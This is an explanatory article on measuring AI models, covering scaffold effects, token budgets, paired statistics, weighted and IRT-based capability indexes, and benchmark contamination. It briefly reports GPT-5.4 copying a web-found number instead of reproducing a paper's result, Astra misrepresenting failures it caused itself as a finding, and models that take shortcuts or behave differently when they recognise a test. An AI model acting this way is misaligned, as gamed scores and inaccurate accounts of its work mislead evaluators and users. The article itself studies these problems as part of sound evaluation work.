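CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected its hardest version and ran three models, each in three scaffolds, on the resulting 39 tasks. The scaffolds were CORE-Agent, from the benchmark's creators; OpenCode, which is open source; and the model developer's own product (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's).

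| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |

A tester who used only CORE-Agent would report that Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points. In the developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.4 leads by one task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reasoning settings also differ between some model-scaffold combinations, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, so the scaffold accounts for most of the 44-point difference between its two scores.

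Based on the transcripts, a likely reason is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. When an agent did this after failing to run the paper's code, it was right only about half the time. Some of the trouble began in the test environment. In one task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment, while Opus 4.6 noticed the broken links and repaired them. Repairing a broken environment is a useful skill, but few readers of the scores would guess that it contributed to the gap.

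The scaffold can affect which tasks a model solves even when the overall score stays the same. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcome differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

A scaffold that helps one model may hurt a closely related one. On CORE-Bench Hard, the earlier version of the test, Batzner and colleagues found that Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent for both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised accuracy substantially for one model and lowered it for the other.

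A model can reach the same accuracy in two scaffolds at different costs. *CocoaBench* (2026) has 153 everyday digital tasks, nearly all of which combine at least two of vision, web search and coding. GPT-5.4 solved 45.1% of them in both Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, but the average task cost $0.75 in Codex and $1.09 in OpenClaw, or about $1.66 and $2.42 per solved task. In the benchmark's own shared scaffold, which was built for fair comparison, GPT-5.4 solved only 36.6% at $2.31 a task, or about $6.31 per solved task.

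Changing the scaffold didn't change the order of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 trailed GPT-5.4 by 21 points in the shared scaffold, by 11 in OpenClaw and by 20 when each model ran in its own developer's product. A poor scaffold can even lower both models' scores without changing the gap between them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12% when a general-purpose scaffold replaced one for software work, leaving the gap at 22 points.

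How often the order changes depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise, and the true value for OnlineMind2Web could plausibly be as high as 0.577. High overall agreement, as on CORE-Bench Hard, doesn't rule out a bad match between a model and a scaffold, like that of GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent on the corrected version.

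The best evidence that scaffolds matter less than models comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which reports that the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. The calculation treats a score as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect, the difficulty of the benchmark and random error. It assumes that a scaffold adds the same number of points to every model, so it averages out cases where a scaffold helps one model and hurts another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) looks for those cases and finds that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking within a benchmark, and that such effects can cancel out when averaged over several benchmarks. A single shared scaffold is probably good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for choosing between close rivals, which is the choice most buyers face.

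### How METR keeps its measurements comparable

METR, a non-profit evaluator, compares models released years apart, so it needs a method that changes as little as possible. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes people, in most cases by paying experts to do it. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, this was originally about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results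 on the rest.

OpenAI cites METR's method as a good example of a fixed setup. METR keeps the tasks, the human times, the scoring and the curve the same for all models in a batch of estimates, but it picks a scaffold for each new model after trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. The scaffold is often ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. METR therefore standardises how it chooses a setup while letting the setup vary to suit each model.

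If METR's scaffolds were much worse than commercial products, its time horizon estimates would be too low. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked this by comparing them on two models, resampling the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

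One possible reason is that people mostly use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also admits that its connections to the two products were rough and that small changes might have improved their performance. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would probably have disadvantaged one of them.

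In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, and moved from Vivaria, the toolkit it had built in 2023, to Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates of the horizons of 14 models. These were necessary because the same model can have different horizons on the two versions. GPT-5's was 138 minutes on the old version and 214 on the new one. A later model with a horizon of 180 minutes on the new version would wrongly appear better than GPT-5 if compared with GPT-5's old figure.

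METR also tested how much of the change came from the toolkit. It compared five models on the old tasks in both programs:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because of Vivaria's scaffold and prompts. The other differences could be due to chance. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran in both programs had almost the same horizons in each. METR concludes that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and random variation.

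The new version also made progress look faster. It lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Nineteen of the 33 models on the old version have no new estimate. Some were too weak to affect the trend or would have needed a different scaffold. Others were no longer available to the public, so a tester who depends on closed models can't always redo an old comparison.

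### What a larger budget changes

METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to 32 million in Claude Code, the estimated time horizon barely changed. Other tests are far more sensitive to the token limit. On cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

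A low token limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person. One cyber range would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a test stops at 10 million, a model that could have finished with more tokens fails in the same way as a model that could not have finished with any number of tokens.

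McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual, all in one simple scaffold. These are the average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
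| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets were already large and less than doubled. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

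The gains may be larger than a user would see, because the models could submit up to 999 answers to a question and only one had to be correct. In half the runs, they also learned after each attempt whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of several answers is the good one.

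Giving two models equal budgets also requires deciding what to equalise. Equal token limits may still allow different amounts of text and lead to different costs. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% score of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort but cost about 60% less.

A tester can also use the same total budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the ten short attempts, although that result is based on only 12 problems.

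Newer models generally benefit more from a large token budget, so a low limit can understate their lead. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend of progress was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

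### Two models that change places

Suppose a tester runs two invented models, Alder and Birch, on the 200 bookkeeping tasks, with the same scaffold and a limit of 10 million tokens per task. The log shows how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The tester can therefore work out the score for any lower limit from the same runs:

score at limit *t* = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all runs

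The cost per success is the average cost of an attempt at that limit, including failures, divided by the score. At the highest limit, for example, Birch's attempts cost $8.00 on average and succeed 80% of the time, so the cost per success is $10.00.

| Token limit per task | Alder's score | Birch's score | Alder's cost per success | Birch's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45% | 25% | $0.67 | $1.44 |
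| 300,000 | 56% | 43% | $0.89 | $1.95 |
| 1 million | 60% | 60% | $1.50 | $3.33 |
| 3 million | 61% | 73% | $1.97 | $5.48 |
| 10 million | 62% | 80% | $2.58 | $10.00 |

A report on tests with a limit of 300,000 tokens would correctly show Alder 13 points ahead, while one on tests with a limit of 3 million would correctly show Birch 12 points ahead. A better report plots both models' scores against the token limit on a logarithmic scale and includes the cost per success and the margin of error.

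The report should also state whether the curves have levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the highest token limit from the score at the highest limit, then divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. This gives the gain to expect from a tenfold increase in the limit if the trend continues. They regard a gain of less than one point as weak growth. If Birch scores 77% at 5 million tokens and 80% at 10 million, the expected gain is about 10 points, so its 80% is a lower bound on what it can do. If Alder scores 62% at both limits, it has levelled off, at least in this scaffold.

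The cost figures help a buyer choose. At the highest limit, Alder solves 124 tasks for $320 in total, and Birch solves 160 for $1,600, so the additional 36 tasks cost about $36 each. If a human bookkeeper would do them for $20 each, the shop should use Alder and give the bookkeeper the tasks Alder can't solve, provided the shop can tell which answers are wrong. If the bookkeeper charges $60 each, Birch is the better choice.

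OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success for dangerous abilities because a low success rate can be misleading. An agent that completes an attack in 5% of attempts looks weak, but if each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect one success for about $1,000. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the agent always succeeds on a few targets and always fails on the others, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks, the attacker gains nothing by retrying a target after a failure.

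## From scores to rankings: uncertainty and combined indexes

Most readers want to see a list of test scores sorted. Sorting always produces a first and a last place, even if chance explains every difference on the list. Combining several tests into one number adds another problem, because someone has to decide how much each test counts.

### When a three-point lead is real

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented models, answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, and Birch answers 650. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give slightly different scores, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), which gives 1.48 percentage points for Alder's 68% and 1.51 for Birch's 65%.

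If Alder and Birch had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.48² + 1.51²), or 2.11 points. The three-point gap would then be about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call it a real difference.

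But Alder and Birch answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them question by question. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Birch right | Birch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder right** | 620 | 60 |
| **Alder wrong** | 30 | 290 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 910 questions, so those questions don't affect the gap. Only Alder is right on 60 of the remaining 90, and only the other model is right on 30. If the models were equally good, each of the 90 would be like a fair coin toss, and the lead after 90 tosses would have a standard error of √90, or about 9.5 questions. Alder's lead of 30 questions is therefore about 3.2 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 comparisons.

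The first calculation gave a weaker result because it ignored the fact that models tend to get the same questions wrong. A benchmark that happens to contain too many hard questions lowers both scores, and most of that error cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If the two models' results were unrelated, Alder and Birch would disagree on about 446 questions, and 30 divided by √446 is 1.4, as in the first calculation.

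Error bars on a leaderboard can therefore mislead a careful reader. The paired comparison shows that Alder clearly leads Birch, but their 95% intervals overlap, from 65.1% to 70.9% for Alder and from 62.0% to 68.0% for Birch, so they look tied. Readers can't make the paired comparison from published averages because it requires the individual answers, which launch tables leave out and the *Every Eval Ever* format treats as optional.

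Both calculations also treat the questions as independent. If ten questions concern the same spreadsheet, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so the benchmark contains less information than its size suggests. In a long ranking, some models can also appear to differ by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, about nine pairs would still appear to differ under the two-standard-error rule.

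### This benchmark or questions like it

A score can vary because the benchmark might have contained other questions, or because the model might have answered the same questions differently. Which of these matters depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained.

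Take the 200 bookkeeping tasks and two models that both average 80%. One solves the same 160 tasks every time and never solves the other 40. The other has an 80% chance on every task. A single run can't tell them apart, but their scores are uncertain in different ways. Let *B* be how much the chance of success varies between tasks, *W* how much the results vary within a task from one run to the next (both as variances), *n* the number of tasks and *k* the number of runs per task. Then:

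- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(*W* / (*n* × *k*))
- standard error of generalized accuracy = √(*B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*))

For a model that averages 80%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The first model has only *B* and the second only *W*, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
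|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 160 tasks every time | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 80% chance on every task | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Ten runs make the second model's score much more precise. They don't make the first model's score any more precise, because only more tasks would show how that model handles tasks outside the benchmark.

Many testers calculate one error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, and don't specify whether it applies to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark even if the evidence is too weak to show that they would differ on similar questions.

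Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, which is widely used in other sciences but rarely in AI testing. This statistical model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. They applied it to 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method needs more assumptions, and the intervals will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong, but it offers ways to check some of them.

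The method also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. Models changed their answers between runs more often on the logic task, while the penguin questions varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic task, and new questions for the penguin task.

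On GPQA Diamond, the 22 models found the chemistry questions hardest, but the question writers' difficulty labels barely predicted which questions the models missed. People and models may find different things difficult, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a "hard" subset built from such labels may not be hard for models.

Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for a company choosing a model, because the company will ask the model new questions. But this measure covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so the error bar on a science exam score doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the result carries over to bookkeeping.

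### A weighted average of nine tests

One way to cover more ground is to average several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a widely used example. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which combines nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for 25%:

| Category | Test | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects that end in files) | 91 tasks | 15% |
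| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows in business software) | 657 tasks | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 tasks | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 tasks | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific command-line work) | 70 tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 40 problems | 10% |
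| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 questions | 10% |

Because the weights don't depend on how many questions each test has, some questions count far more than others. One CritPt physics problem is worth 0.25 index points and one HLE-Diamond question 0.01, so solving one more CritPt problem offsets missing 25 HLE-Diamond questions. The weighting also affects the error bars. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of the four coding and science tests and always gets the same tasks right, so that repeated runs add no information. The choice of tasks on those four tests alone then gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points. A paired comparison of two models would usually be more precise, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

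The index also combines different kinds of evidence. Ten of AA-Omniscience's 15 percentage points are for correct answers, and the other five are for a low rate of hallucination, or made-up answers. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent violates a guardrail. A model can therefore gain index points by behaving better without becoming more capable. AA-Briefcase contributes an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' outputs, while most of the other tests contribute the share of tasks completed.

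No measurement can establish the right weights, because they express what someone considers important. Suppose Alder and Birch get these invented category scores:

| Category | Alder | Birch | Equal weights | An office's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 70 | 60 | 25% | 40% |
| Coding | 50 | 70 | 25% | 20% |
| Science | 40 | 50 | 25% | 10% |
| General | 72 | 56 | 25% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **Alder 58.0, Birch 59.0** | **Alder 63.6, Birch 59.8** |

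With equal weights Birch leads by one point, and with the office's weights Alder leads by almost four. Moving four percentage points of weight from coding to knowledge work, so that they count for 21% and 29% instead of 25% each, would be enough to put Alder slightly ahead. But a model that scored higher in all four categories would lead under any weights, so readers can use the category scores to check whether the order depends on the index maker's choice of weights.

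A test's published weight may also differ from its real influence. If every model scores between 90% and 92% on a test that counts for a quarter of the index, that test can separate two models by at most half a point. A test that counts for a tenth of the index, with scores between 20% and 80%, can separate them by six points. A saturated test therefore has little effect on the ranking even before anyone removes it. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations, along with earlier versions of FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

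Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other single metric. That may be true for a reader who wants one number and has no particular use in mind. A buyer with a specific use in mind can apply different weights to the same test results.

### Linking models that never took the same test

A weighted average requires every model to take every test. Old models have rarely taken new tests, and evaluators have little interest in running new models on tests that became too easy years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to put old and new models on one scale despite these gaps. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as combining 41 benchmarks, fewer than the 59 on the organisation's list.

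The index borrows from item response theory, a set of methods that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Its central formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%.

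Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has one of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, α(*C* − *D*) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
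|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty, but it gives the index little information about much weaker or stronger ones, which all score close to 0% or 100%. WeirdML separates models less clearly but over a wider range of ability.

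Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that share none. Suppose Oak is an old model that took only an easy test, and Pine is a new one that took only a hard test. A third model, Elm, took both. All the numbers are invented, and both tests have a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 50% | not tested |
| Elm | 80% | 20% |
| Pine | not tested | 50% |

Solving the formula for the difference gives *C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. Elm's 80% on the easy test puts its capability 13.9 points above that test's difficulty, and its 20% on the hard test puts its capability 13.9 points below the hard test's difficulty. If Elm's capability is 130, the easy test has a difficulty of about 116 and the hard test one of about 144. Oak and Pine each scored 50%, so their capabilities equal the difficulties of the tests they took, 116 and 144. The formula also predicts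 that Oak would score about 6% on the hard test.

Pine's estimated capability now depends on how well someone tested Elm. If a poor scaffold had reduced Elm's score on the hard test from 20% to 10%, the test would seem harder, with a difficulty of about 152. Pine's estimate would rise by eight points even though Pine and its score hadn't changed. In the real index, many models connect each pair of benchmarks, so one bad result distorts the estimates less. Epoch AI also adjusts the scores to a common range and includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%.

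Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each quantity, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date, training cost and developer don't affect its estimate.

The formula depends only on differences between capabilities and difficulties, so the scale needs reference points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

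### How much one number can describe

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method with financial support from Google DeepMind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and they test how well the simplification works. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The capability scores also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Models that do well on one benchmark evidently tend to do well on others.

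But the errors in the predictions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires image understanding, several Claude models fell short of their predictions and Gemini models exceeded theirs. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that two underlying traits were needed to explain most of the variation in scores. One resembles the general capability in the index. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", which means being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

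Epoch AI's separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics show the same problem in newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A software company that chose by the general index would pick Astra, the model with the lower software engineering score.

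These leads are also small compared with how much the scores can move. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points more than Lee had reported. That change is as large as Astra's lead in the earlier comparison. Anyone comparing two scores should therefore take both from the same edition of the index.

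The units are a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, points out that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed its scale. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one that scores 150, just as 22 degrees Celsius is not 10% hotter than 20.

The essay's stronger objection concerns the distances between models. With the logistic curve and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. The index also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank models but can't show that one improvement was twice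 as large as another.

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. That looks like steady progress, but under their conversion formula the same gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, which looks explosive. Both scales rank the models in nearly the same order, so the objection is more serious for claims about the speed of progress than for a buyer who wants to know which model is better.

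Coverage is a more practical weakness. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, or about 19% of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources that generally hadn't used the same scaffold for every model, so the index may partly measure scaffold quality. Ho and colleagues also think that their benchmarks overrepresent mathematics and reasoning, and that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, which few models have done well on.

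The choice of benchmarks affects the ECI much as weights would, although the index has no published weights. Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses the average score on each benchmark because the individual answers are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its influence. A field with many benchmarks therefore has more influence on the index than a field with few.

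Since Epoch AI publishes its code, a developer could fit the same formula to its own private results. The numbers would look like ECI scores, but the shared formula wouldn't make them comparable with the public ones. Even with the same two anchor models, the scores would reflect the developer's own test selection and setups. The choice of tests alone can change a model's score and ranking, as Astra's scores of 166, 170 and 164 show.

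### What a tie on an index can hide

In November 2026, two models that roughly tied at the top of the ECI performed very differently on work that Epoch AI's staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from the organisation and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

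In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and scored them on the share of an employee's requirements that they met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. A score of 65% doesn't mean that either model could do 65% of the work, because every output would have needed revision or been useless, and the requirements they missed may have been the hardest.

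In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, so an index built from benchmarks probably gives judgement too little weight.

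The 17-point gap is itself uncertain, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so 17 points would be a little over two standard errors. The scores also understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do, because the researchers removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. The study gives stronger evidence that models tied on the index can differ greatly than it does about how much they would differ in another office.

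An index can also hide how often a model fails on easy tasks. In the same month, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models on them several times.

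On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given several chances, they succeeded at least once in every family. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best of them as GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 92.4%. Part of the drop from the single-try scores is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each of four answers gets all four right 89% of the time.

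Models that look alike on the most generous score can differ widely on the consistent score. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families with at least one success ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share with consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. These shares correspond to pass@3 and pass^3, respectively. A shop that lets an agent process refunds without supervision needs the consistent success that pass^3 measures.

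The questions are easy, but at least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would seem absurd. The models would therefore make fewer mistakes on an ordinary set of easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Artificial Analysis tests image understanding separately from its Intelligence Index, so a model could misread many of the pictures without lowering its score on that index.

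## Leaked tests, shortcuts and models that notice the test

Error bars and paired comparisons account for chance, but they don't help if one of the models has seen the questions, found a shortcut that avoids the intended task, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. A longer test of the same kind can make matters worse, because it narrows the margin of error around a wrong result.

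A problem that affects every model equally often leaves their order intact. Take 1,000 questions on which Alder would score 68% and Birch 65% if neither had seen them. If a share *c* of the questions leaks to a model that would otherwise score *a*, and the model then gets every leaked question right, its result is:

score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

If the same 10% of questions leak to both models, Alder scores 71.2% and Birch 68.5%, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7. If they leak only to Birch, it beats Alder 68.5% to 68%. Leaking about 9% of the questions to Birch alone is enough to cancel Alder's lead.

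### How test questions reach a model

Developers train models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions. A model trained after a benchmark came out may have learned from these posts, which older models can't have done, so this contamination tends to exaggerate progress from one generation to the next. OpenAI also counts training on close variants of a question as contamination, and advises testers to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A model that gives the shop's refund total before opening the file of orders has probably seen the answer. A model that can't recite a question may still have learned from it.

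An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the lowest, web addresses in the search results reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number, which shifts the agent's search from the subject to the benchmark before it has opened a page. At the middle level, the agent finds leaked context about the question, which narrows its search. At the highest, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

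These leaks favour agents that search persistently or have a better search engine. Turning off web access would stop the leaks, but in a test of research agents it would also remove the skill the test is supposed to measure.

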